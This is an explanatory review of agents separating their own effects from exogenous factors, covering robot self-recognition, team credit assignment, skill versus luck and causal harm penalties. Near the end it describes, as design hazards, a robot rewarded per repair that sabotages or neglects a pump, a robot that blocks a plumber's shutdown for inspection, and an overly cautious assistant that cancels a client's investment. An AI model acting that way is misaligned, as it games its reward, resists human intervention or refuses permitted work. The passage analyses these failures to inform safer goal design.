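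Even the one-way model assumes that the agent has no effect on e, and whether that holds can depend on the scale of the agent's actions. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026), which divides the state by what the agent can control, names automated trading as a prominent application. A trader who buys a hundred shares can treat the price as exogenous, but buying a tenth of the company would drive the price up. A model trained only on small trades would not capture this effect.

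The answer also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Seitzer and colleagues' general model links two things whenever one could ever affect the other, however unlikely that is, so everything is linked to everything else. They recover a useful division only by asking what the agent can affect in its present situation. A delivery robot may be unable to affect a pedestrian on the far side of the road now, but ten seconds later the pedestrian may step aside because the robot is coming. The pedestrian's path then depends on both the robot's actions and the pedestrian's own decisions.

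## Telling one's own effects from those of other agents

Pedestrians are harder for a delivery robot to account for than wind or gravity because they react to it, for example by stepping aside. The robot can learn what the wind does by standing still, since the wind blows the same way whether or not the robot moves, but standing still near pedestrians shows only how they behave around a stationary robot. Other agents may also have bodies like the robot's, and they may move when it moves because they are reacting to the same event or copying the robot.

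Several agents can also act on the same thing at once. In *Synthetic agency*, Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi (2019) describe a boy who fires a toy gun at a target and seems to miss, but the target falls anyway. If he is alone, he infers that his shot knocked it over, but he is less sure if other children are shooting too. Suppose three children fire together and each hits half the time. When the target falls, there is a 57% chance that the boy hit it, but only a 14% chance that his was the only hit. In the other 86% of cases, the target would have fallen without him.

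### Recognising a reflection by its timing

A robot that sees a moving arm can check whether the arm moves when it sends a command and stays still when it doesn't, a relationship psychologists call contingency. Infants begin to perceive contingencies between felt and seen movement soon after birth, according to Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*. The robot can also check the delay. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes an early robot that learned the usual time between its commands and the motion it saw. Suppose motion must begin within a 100-millisecond window to count as the robot's own, and a person nearby starts a movement every 2 seconds on average, independently of the robot's commands. About 5% of commands will match the person's movements by chance, but three in a row will match only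 about once in 8,000 tries.

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used these cues to let a robot with a seven-jointed arm recognise itself in a mirror. The robot had no model of where its hand would appear in the reflection, so it had to learn one:

1. The robot waves its hand left and right, with pauses of random length. Software finds the largest moving patch in the camera image and records its position and the directions of motion.
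2. A neural network estimates how likely it is that this motion results from the arm's current movement. The researchers trained it beforehand on what the robot sees when it waves in front of itself.
3. If the motion fits, the robot stores the patch's position with its joint angles. After 200 samples or 20 seconds, it trains a second network to predict the position from the angles. This is a forward model of its reflection.
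4. The robot keeps waving and compares the predicted positions with the observed ones.

Each comparison adds ln c − e²/(2σ²), plus a constant, to the running evidence that the robot is seeing itself. Here c is the probability from step 2, e is the prediction error and σ is the typical size of that error. An error of 3σ lowers the total by 4.5 compared with a perfect match, which makes the likelihood about 90 times smaller. The program then rescales and smooths the total into a score that Lanillos and colleagues treat as the probability of "this is me".

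At first the robot predicted poorly and did not recognise itself. After about ten seconds of learning, its prediction errors fell and the score rose. It recognised itself in all 100 runs, ten at each of ten positions in front of the mirror.

The researchers then replaced the mirror with a similar robot that made the same movements, but with its own random pauses. The first robot could not learn to predict the other's hand from its own joint angles, so the errors stayed large and it correctly decided that it was not seeing itself. It also decided that a person who tried to copy it was not itself, because even a small delay lowered the score. As a side effect, the robot's arm sometimes followed the other agent's hand as if imitating it, because the controller moved the arm to reduce prediction errors.

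### What a perfect imitator defeats

Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised agent for itself. Two identical robots running the same program from the same clock would make this mistake. The random pauses between waves stop an imitator from anticipating the next one, and a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to it. But a machine that receives the robot's commands over a fast network could copy each wave within milliseconds.

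The score measures only how well "this is me" explains the motion. A Bayesian calculation would also measure how well "this is someone else" explains it. Both explanations fit a perfect imitator equally well, so the probability of "this is me" would stay at its starting value however long the robot watched. The robot could tell the two bodies apart if an event affected only one of them. For example, if a ball hit the imitator's arm, the robot would see the impact without feeling it.

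In a sense the robot would be right about the imitator, because the imitator would not have waved if the robot hadn't. Whether the robot causes a movement is a separate question from whether the moving thing is part of its body. In *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025) define a body as whatever an AI system's control signals drive. Their program sends signals in random order, including "no signal", and compares how each object changes after each one. Suppose it sends a signal on 5 of 10 steps and an object moves on exactly those 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 steps out of 10, and only 2 of them give a difference this large, so a result like this would occur by chance 0.8% of the time.

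In simulations, other agents that moved at random or in fixed patterns hardly affected the program's accuracy. In a room with a mirror, the program looked for a group of drones and their reflections, both of which counted as correct answers. It found 95% of them, and 97% of the objects it picked out were correct. The program would also pick out an imitator that responded immediately. Sun and colleagues assume that each change depends only on the current signal, so an agent that responds a moment later violates the assumption.

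### Matching a posture to a body

A robot can also recognise itself by posture instead of timing. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a network for a humanoid robot with 29 joints, using a fixed camera in front of it. The network receives the robot's joint angles and heading and the outlines of two bodies in the image, but no label showing which one is the robot. It learns to match the angles to an outline in the current image better than to any outline in images from other moments. The other body's outline doesn't depend on the robot's joints, so only the robot's own outline helps the network make this match.

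On new images, the network picked the right body 99.69% of the time when the other body was a person, and 99.50% of the time when it was an identical robot in simulation. Guessing would give 50%. Given the same scenes and joint angles, GPT-5.5 scored 43% and 62%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% and 59%.

The tests did not include an imitator. In the simulation, the two robots' postures came from separate sets of recordings. The network would probably do worse than a timing test at telling the robot from someone copying its slow movements a quarter of a second late, because it processes one moment at a time and the two postures would be nearly the same.

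The robot then used the outlines it had selected to learn a three-dimensional model of its body, which helped it reach out and touch a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. The model's accuracy depends on whether the selected outlines are the robot's own. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two bodies in some of the training images, the model began to include false parts around the other agent. Its overlap with the true body, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.90 with no images swapped to 0.72 with 30% swapped and 0.11 with half swapped.

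General-purpose systems still have trouble with mirrors. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models from 2025 or earlier could use a mirror to move a simulated hand to a mark on their own body. People always succeeded, while the best model succeeded 17% of the time. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added mirrors to manipulation tasks for five current robot systems. Average success fell by 10.8 percentage points for the least affected system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by 56.7 points for the most affected. Some robots reached for the reflections of objects. The mirrors were also physical obstacles, but in comparisons with plain panels of the same shape, at least half of the failures that only the mirror caused involved no contact with the mirror or the panel.

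### When another agent answers

A reply is, like an imitator's wave, both an effect of one agent's action and another agent's own act. Suppose a household robot asks a person where the cup is, and the person says "in the kitchen". Compared with doing nothing, the robot caused the entire answer, because the person would otherwise have stayed silent. (If the answer takes a few seconds, a comparison that covers only one step attributes it entirely to the person.)

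A factored state model separates what a robot can influence, the endogenous part, from what it can't, the exogenous part. If a robot asks a person where a cup is and the person says "kitchen", the person's speech is endogenous, as it is even while the robot is silent, because the robot could prompt it. The cup's location is exogenous, because asking doesn't move the cup. The answer depends on both, so it fits only the looser model, in which the exogenous part can affect the endogenous part. Under a comparison with doing nothing, the word "kitchen" is the robot's effect, whereas in the factored model the robot prompted the answer but its content came from outside.

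Neither method shows that the person contributed a decision. The person could have refused, and then there would have been no answer, so by the same comparison the person also caused the whole answer. Two agents can each be fully responsible for the same event, so their shares can add up to more than 100%.

This distinction matters when judging a decision that involved several agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments to a clinician, who can override it. Suppose treatments C and E each save 30% of patients and D saves 90%. The clinician accepts C when the AI recommends it, but considers E a mistake and gives D instead. Recommending E therefore saves 90% of patients, compared with 30% for recommending C, although E is no better than C.

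The agent-specific effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the clinician. To calculate it, the AI's recommendation stays at C, but the clinician acts as if it had been E. In this example the clinician gives D, so the effect is the full 60 points and none of the benefit comes from E itself. In a simulation with a fairly trusting clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 points. For close to 40% of them, the effect through the clinician alone was more than 75 points.

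A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the total effect of an action into the part that comes through agents' later actions and the part that comes through changes in the environment. In one simulated case in which treatment failed, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have given it an 82% chance of success. The method attributed 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. An agent that only gives instructions can affect the outcome only through agents' later actions. Both this method and the earlier one rely on assumptions about how chance affects events, and in a test of the earlier one, a wrong assumption made some estimates much less accurate.

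### Credit within a team

Agents that learn together often receive a single score for the whole team, which doesn't show who earned it. A difference reward compares the team's score with what it would have been if one agent had done something else:

D = r(s, u) − r(s, u with agent i's action replaced by c)

Here r is the team's score, s is the state, u is the list of everyone's actions and c is a default action, such as standing still. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001.

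An agent's difference reward is the team's score minus what the team would have scored without that agent. Suppose a team of three robots gets one point for each parcel it delivers. Robot A takes parcel 1, while B and C both go for parcel 2. The team scores 2. Without A it would have scored 1, so A's difference reward is 1. Without B, C would still have delivered parcel 2, so B's difference reward is 0, and so is C's. If C goes for parcel 3 instead, the team scores 3 and C's difference reward rises to 1. An agent that raises its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount, because what the team would have scored without the agent doesn't depend on what the agent does.

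However, the rewards don't add up to the team's score. B and C each get nothing for parcel 2, although one of them had to go to it. If both learn from this at the same time, both may switch to parcel 3 and leave parcel 2 behind.

Computing a difference reward usually requires a simulator to replay the situation, and someone has to choose the default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids both requirements with a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the team's future score from the state and all the agents' actions. Each agent's baseline is the critic's average prediction over that agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it takes them, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

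Suppose C currently goes for parcel 2 60% of the time, goes for parcel 3 30% of the time and stays still 10% of the time. With A and B acting as before, the team scores 3 if C goes for parcel 3 and 2 otherwise, so the baseline is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.3. Going for parcel 3 earns C a credit of 0.7, and either other choice earns −0.3. The gap between parcel 3 and staying still is 1, as it was with the difference reward. Once C always chooses parcel 3, the credit for that choice falls to zero, which here only means that C has nothing left to improve.

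Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit was a separate agent that saw only its surroundings. They compared it with agents that learned separately and with a version that used the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline, the expected score in the current state.

| Team | Wins, separate learning | Wins, ordinary baseline | Wins, COMA |
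|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% |

Much of the gain came from giving the critic information about the whole battle, and the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points. Later work has found weaknesses in the method. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls basing the critic on the state incorrect, and uses the agents' observation histories instead. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that the baseline for a state is accurate only if the agent has tried each action there often enough.

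### If the others would have adjusted

Both the difference reward and COMA's baseline hold the other agents' current actions fixed, which can give an agent too much credit. If A had stayed still, B might have noticed parcel 1 and taken it instead of duplicating C's trip. The team would then still have scored 2, but the difference reward gives A a credit of 1. Holding actions fixed can also give too little credit. In the cup example, it would make the robot's question worthless, as if the person would have answered without being asked.

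Holding the other agents' actions fixed is correct when everyone chooses simultaneously, because no agent can react to a choice it hasn't seen. COMA's critic also accounts for later reactions, since it predicts the score that follows if the others keep behaving as they usually do. It doesn't predict how their usual behavior would change if agent A regularly stayed still.

Another way to measure an agent's effect is to have its partner act again without the agent's contribution. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models to solve maths problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers without the Thinker's reasoning, and the Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score for this answer. The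 Solver's credit can't be calculated this way, because without the Solver there is no answer.

On the main test, MATH500, this credit beat a shared reward for all four base models, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, one model's accuracy rose from 25% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%.

The credit for a single problem is also very noisy. Suppose the Solver is right 60% of the time with or without the notes, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The Thinker contributes nothing, but its credit will be +1 on 24% of problems and −1 on another 24% because the Solver's two attempts happen to differ. These errors cancel out only over many problems.

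## Planning and learning without mistaking luck for skill

An agent that ignores everything it can't control will ignore distractions, such as a television in the background, but also things that matter, such as traffic. In the road-crossing game Freeway, the agent controls only the chicken's position. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that the slowest-changing feature a program learned from the whole screen followed the two slowest cars. When the program learned only from what the agent controls, the feature followed the chicken. The chicken's position is the better basis for practice tasks, because an agent rewarded for changes in the car feature would earn the bonus as the cars drove by, whatever it did.

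To cross the road safely, though, the agent must predict more than the chicken's position. Suppose the chicken needs one step to reach lane 1 and another to reach lane 2, and a car will pass the crossing point in lane 2 at step 2. If the chicken sets off at once, the car hits it. If it waits one step, it reaches lane 2 at step 3, after the car has gone. To work out that it should wait, the agent must combine a forecast of the chicken's steps with a forecast of the cars' movements.

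A model that leaves out the cars can still provide useful hints. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) models Freeway as an empty road that the chicken crosses from position 6 to position 180. In this model, the best plan is always to move up. An agent learning the full game can use this plan for guidance, but following it blindly would mean walking into cars.

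### Forecasting the traffic once

The cars in Freeway move the same way whatever the chicken does, so a planner can forecast them once and test every plan against that forecast. With 1,000 candidate plans of 20 steps each, it forecasts 20 steps of traffic instead of 20,000.

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, built a learning agent on this idea. Its world model has one branch that receives the agent's actions, one that does not, and one for the static background. An inverse model trains the action branch to represent what the agent controls. To choose an action, the agent first runs the action-free branch several steps ahead. The policy then has the form

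π(a_t | s_t, e_t, e_{t+1}, …, e_{t+τ})

where s is the endogenous state, e is the exogenous state and τ is how far ahead the forecast runs.

The engineers decide whether the policy receives e. They included it for driving, where e contains the other vehicles, and left it out for simulated bodies that had to move in front of distracting videos. With the videos playing, the agent scored 911 on a walking task and 659 on a running task, compared with 655 and 475 for a standard world model. These scores show the benefit of discarding what the agent can't control, but the agent relied on people to determine that discarding it was safe.

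*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023), which extends Iso-Dream, treats other vehicles as partly controllable because their drivers react to what the agent does. The agent then cannot use a single traffic forecast for every plan, since a plan that cuts in front of a lorry makes the lorry brake.

### Learning from yesterday's weather

An agent doesn't need experiments to learn to forecast things it doesn't influence. *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (Baros, Cohen and Reisinger, 2025) gives the example of planning a flight. The plane has almost no effect on the weather, so a planner with a record of last Tuesday's wind and a model of how much fuel the plane burns in a given wind can work out how any flight plan would have fared that day, including plans nobody flew.

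A planner can learn patterns that arose in its records by chance. Suppose an investor has ten records of a share price over two days. In each record, the price changed by a different amount on the first day, then rose or fell by 1 at random on the second. A flexible enough strategy can memorise which first-day changes came before a rise and so bet correctly in all ten records, even though it bets before seeing the second day's change. On new data, it gains nothing on average.

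Baros and colleagues call this overlearning. To counter it, they add a penalty that stops the strategy from fitting individual records too closely. Under their assumptions, the gap between the strategy's performance on the n records and on new data is at most proportional to 1/n.

### Asking for a high score

Some agents learn from recordings by copying what went well. The Decision Transformer (2021) uses the kind of neural network behind language models. It learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it and from the return, the total reward the episode went on to earn. An engineer then enters a high return, and the network produces the actions that accompanied such returns in the recordings.

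Suppose the recordings contain 100 plays of a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1, and 100 choices of a safe option that always pays 5. About ten of the lottery plays earned 10. If the engineer asks for a return of 10, the policy plays the lottery every time and earns 1 on average. If the engineer asks for 5, it takes the safe option and earns 5.

The policy has learned P(a | return = 10), the probability of each action given a return of 10, but to choose well it would need the average return that each action causes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high return favours actions with a small chance of a very good result over actions with a good average. The method finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the engineer asks for the return that the best policy would actually earn. The survey also reports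 that a small, simple network matches the Decision Transformer on most tasks in a standard set, so changing the network is unlikely to fix the problem.

One remedy, from *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), is to sort the recordings into groups and replace each return with its group's average. If all the ticket buyers are in one group, winning and losing tickets both get the average return of 1. But the sorting can fail when the program can't learn a good model of the environment.

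### What the policy may know about the future

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a learned description of the future, z. During training, a network computes z from the whole recorded episode, and the policy learns to predict each action from z and the history so far. The description must satisfy two conditions at every step:

I(r; z | h, a) = 0 and I(s′; z | h, a) = 0

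Here h is the history up to and including the current state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. I is mutual information, which measures how much z helps predict r or s′ when h and a are known. So z may contain information about what the agent will do, but not about random outcomes.

In the lottery, z = "won" breaks the first condition. A ticket pays 10 with probability 0.1, but someone who also knows z can predict the 10 with certainty. A description such as "bought a ticket" satisfies both conditions because it adds no information beyond the action.

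Another network, V, learns the average return for each description z. To act, the program draws many possible descriptions, picks the one with the highest V and gives it to the policy. "Bought a ticket" has a value of 1 and "took the safe option" has a value of 5, so the program takes the safe option.

A simpler approach limits the total amount of information in z. Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't distinguish the agent's choices from chance. A tight limit removes information about the actions, and a loose one leaves in information about chance.

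Yang and colleagues prove that their method is consistent, meaning that a policy given z earns V(z) on average. The proof assumes that both conditions hold exactly, that the networks make no errors, and that rewards and transitions follow the same probabilities in the recordings as in the environment. If a captain raises the sail only in wind, a log that leaves out the wind would violate the last assumption. A consistent policy also isn't necessarily the best one possible. Yang and colleagues say that their method still struggles to combine the good part of one recording with the good part of another.

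The first test of the method used two slot machines. In one version, the better machine paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the recorded player chose the better one on only 10% of plays. Wins on each machine therefore made up 9% of all plays, so a policy conditioned on winning chose each machine half the time and won 50% of its plays. The new method came close to the best possible win rate, 90%.

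The next test was a game of crossing a frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The recordings came from a trained agent that took some actions at random. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer and the new method did about equally well. With 50%, the new method did better however slippery the ice was. With 70%, the Decision Transformer hardly improved on plain copying, while the new method still learned reasonable policies. The new method also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated bodies whose movements included random disturbances.

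### When copying successes is safe

In the slot machine test, the policy that asked for a win did badly, but it did much better than the recorded player, who won only 18% of plays. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this is no accident. If a policy exactly imitates the actions from successful episodes, the new probability of an action is

old probability × (success rate after that action / average success rate)

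For the better machine, this is 0.1 × 0.9/0.18 = 0.5. Russo shows that this change never lowers the success rate, but the gain can be tiny. If the two machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the player tries them equally often, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

The lottery does not contradict the proof, because the true goal was to earn as much as possible on average, not to earn 10. A player who chose the ticket and the safe option equally often would earn 3 on average, and imitating the plays that earned 10 lowers this to 1. Russo warns that counting only returns above a threshold as successes can speed up learning, but may also lead it away from the true objective.

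A program could instead count each play as a success with a probability equal to one tenth of its return. Tickets would then succeed 10% of the time and the safe option 50%. A program that imitated these successes would choose the safe option 83% of the time, for an average return of 4.33. Repeating the process would raise the average further.

Developers of language models use the same technique when they train a model on those of its own answers that passed a check. Writing an answer involves no outside luck, since each word the model chooses is added to the text. A model that imitated the successful answers exactly would therefore reproduce their success. Russo notes that where the environment contributes chance, a policy can copy the actions but not the "lucky draws". For example, an agent that booked a cheap flight because a seat happened to come free may not find one when it repeats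 the search.

### Using hindsight to assign credit

An agent that learns by trial and error has to work out which of its actions deserve credit for a result. A standard measure is the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average return if it follows its policy from state s onward. For the player who picks each option half the time, V is 3, so the ticket's advantage is −2 and the safe option's is +2. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return, with the agent's usual behaviour as the baseline.

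The agent doesn't know Q at first, so a simple learner credits each action with the actual return minus V. This gives a winning ticket +7 and a losing one −3. The average credit is the correct −2, but a learner that wins early will learn to buy more tickets. The credit for a ticket has a standard deviation of 3, so it takes about 36 tickets to bring the typical error of the average down to 0.5.

Hindsight can remove some of this noise. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Alice, who is learning soccer, plays badly in a game with children she has never met, but her team wins because her partner Megan turns out to be very good. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, the simple learner gives all her actions a credit of 1, including her mistakes.

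After the game, Alice knows how good her partner Megan is. Suppose a team with a partner that good wins 90% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the credit for Alice's play in a win falls to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Alice may use what she knows about Megan in this calculation because her own play didn't affect how good Megan is.

She must not use everything she knows afterwards to calculate the expected result. If she included the final score, the expected result would always equal the actual one, and her credit would be zero however she played. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to "learned helplessness", because the agent concludes that everything is up to chance.

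The hindsight information Φ must be independent of the action, given x, what the agent knew when it acted. Learning updates that use the credit G − V(x, Φ), where G is the return, then provably point in the right direction on average. The mean square of this credit is also provably no larger than that of the ordinary credit, G − V(x).

The agent learns Φ in three steps that run together:

1. A network reads the whole episode and produces Φ. Training rewards it for making the return easy to predict.
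2. Another network tries to guess the agent's action from x and Φ.
3. If Φ improves the guess, training changes Φ to remove the information about the action.

Step 2 uses an inverse model, but to find and discard whatever identifies the action, which AC-State and similar methods keep.

Mesnard and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in room 1, collects ten apples in room 2, and earns 1 point in room 3 if it has the key to open a door. In the harder version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10 points for a whole episode. An agent that collects them all earns 10 or 100 points, so the 1 point from the key is easy to miss. The apples' value doesn't depend on whether the agent took the key, so the method can legitimately use it in hindsight to judge that choice. The new method learned to open the door quickly and reliably, while a standard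 method needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time. When apples were always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

The method works only if Φ is independent of the action. In a simpler task with almost no random noise, performance fell because a little information about the action leaked into Φ, so the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance. Performance dropped sharply when the experimenters weakened the penalty for leaks.

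### Chance as another player

Pan and Schölkopf measure luck directly by treating chance as an imaginary player called nature. The agent chooses an action, and nature then chooses the next state according to the environment's probabilities. Nature's move has an advantage too, which is the value of the state it chose minus the average value of the states it could have chosen. Without discounting of later rewards, the return of any episode is then exactly

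G = V(s₀) + sum of the agent's advantages + sum of nature's advantages

The agent's advantages are its skill, and nature's are its luck. For the player who chooses equally, the lottery splits as follows:

| What happened | Return | Expected return | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a ticket and won | 10 | 3 | −2 | +9 |
| Bought a ticket and lost | 0 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Took the safe option | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0 |

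The luck of buying a ticket averages 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The skill of buying one depends on what the agent normally does. For an agent that always buys tickets, the expected return is 1, and buying another has a skill of 0 because that is what the agent normally does.

To estimate nature's advantages, the agent has to learn a model of the possible next states. Pan and Schölkopf tested this on five small games modelled on Atari games, with agents that also learned from episodes recorded under earlier policies. The luck term made no difference in games without randomness. In games with randomness, the full method scored highest, followed by a version without the luck term and then a version that corrected for neither skill nor luck.

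### A hundred steps of skill or luck

The advantage measures how good an action is on average, not what it did on one occasion. Buying a ticket has an advantage of −2, even when the ticket wins and the player earns 5 more than the safe option would have paid. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead uses a simulator to replay a particular episode with some of the actions replaced by those of a baseline policy. The simulator reuses the original chance events where the replay matches the episode and draws new ones where it differs.

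Replacing one action at a time can give out too much credit. If an agent must pick up a key and open a door to earn 1 point, replacing either action loses the point, so each gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages an action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be replaced. In each order, the action replaced first accounts for the whole loss and the other for none, so each gets ½. Shapley credits always add up to the observed return minus the return when the baseline policy makes every choice.

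Li and colleagues tested the method on a 100-step task with two possible actions at each step. The first action leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does. The actions between the first and last don't affect the reward. An agent that knows the right last action should choose the skill branch, where its expected reward is twice as high.

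An agent that acts at random earns ½ on average on either branch, so the first action has zero advantage and the agent has no reason to prefer skill until it has learned the last action. Li and colleagues compared the credit that different methods assign here. Only their method gave the first action more credit on a skilled win than on the luck branch. On the luck branch, only their method and the advantage correctly gave the last action zero credit.

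In a version with only the two decisions that matter and a random baseline, a skilled win gives the first action a credit of 0.125 and the last action 0.375. On the luck branch, if the coin lands before the last action, the first action gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, and the last action gets 0. A lucky win therefore gives the first action more credit than a skilled win, so the method separates skill from luck only when credit is averaged over wins and losses.

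They then trained agents with their method, two standard learning algorithms called REINFORCE and PPO, and eight earlier ways of assigning credit, running each 50 times for up to 3,000 episodes. Without added noise, several of the earlier methods did at least as well as the new one. Hindsight credit assignment, which credits an action according to how much more likely it looks once the final state is known, failed even without noise because both branches end in the same observation.

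The experimenters then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the reward at every step. Over 100 steps, this produces a random swing of nearly 30 points in the total, while choosing the right branch adds about half a point. REINFORCE and PPO failed, every other earlier method got worse, and the new method succeeded most often. It did better because the original and the replay share much of the noise, which cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Each of its episodes takes twice as many simulated steps, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

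Credit still depends on the baseline. In a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps, a random baseline spreads the credit almost evenly over the steps. If the baseline policy can already walk to the goal but can't use keys, the steps after the door get almost no credit.

The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Li and colleagues have tried it only in small worlds, not yet on Atari games or simulated robots. It assumes that chance events at different steps are independent. If the simulator's state didn't include Megan's ability, a replay in which Alice passed the ball differently could also give Alice a different partner.

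## Goals that depend on who caused a change

Separating skill from luck helps an agent learn to earn its reward. When designers set the agent's goal, they decide separately whether the reward should depend on who caused a change. Suppose a caretaker robot works in a building with an old water pump. Its designers could reward it whenever the pump is working, whoever keeps it working, or they could reward it for each repair it makes. They could also give it other work and penalise it for damaging the pump.

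A robot that earns reward only for its own repairs gains from letting things break. Suppose a pump breaks down on 10% of days without maintenance but on only 1% of days if the robot oils it every morning, and the robot can repair any breakdown the same day. At one point per repair, the robot earns about 10 points in 1,000 days if it oils the pump, about 100 if it neglects the pump, and 1,000 if it breaks the pump every morning and repairs it every afternoon. Subtracting a point for each breakdown the robot causes removes the gain from sabotage but not from neglect. Also adding a point for each breakdown the robot prevents would only make oiling and neglect equal, at about 100 points each.

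A robot whose goal is for a pump to work will oil it, because each breakdown cuts off the water for some hours. But it may also stop a plumber from switching the pump off for an inspection, because its goal doesn't distinguish the plumber's decision from a fault.

A robot that only has to avoid damaging the pump can succeed by doing nothing, and has no reason to stop a leak that somebody else started. It may even gain by getting somebody else to do the damage. People accept some of this asymmetry between the harm they do and the harm others do. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance that Anthropic gives its language model Claude, under which direct harms are generally worse than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. Comparing what happened with what would have happened if Claude had done nothing would not separate these two kinds of harm, since neither would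 have happened without Claude.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

A goal that depends only on outcomes ignores whether the agent caused them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30 people who would have died and harms nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered without it. An agent whose only goal is that patients survive has no reason to prefer either treatment, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

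To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from the ordinary objective:

V = U − λh

The agent scores each action as U − λh, where U is how well things turn out for the person on average, h is the harm, and λ sets how much the agent avoids causing harm. The harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. A trial that compares survival rates can't reveal this difference in harm, because no patient is both treated and untreated, so the agent needs a causal model of how the treatments work.

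The same confusion can make a cautious agent useless. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and gets back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Suppose the assistant maximises the average return minus 0.004 times the variance. The trade scores 110 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 70, while cancelling, which has no variance, scores 80, so the assistant cancels. With less caution it multiplies the investment, but it never chooses the free $10, however cautious it is. It penalises the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalised only the harm it caused, relative to leaving the investment alone, would never cancel.

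Richens and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any objective that depends only on the action and the outcome, the environment can change in a way that makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Their own measure of harm still requires somebody to choose a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard medical practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being instead, and acknowledges that its verdicts depend heavily on the level chosen.

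### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; b)

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

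d(s; b) = average over all states z of max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

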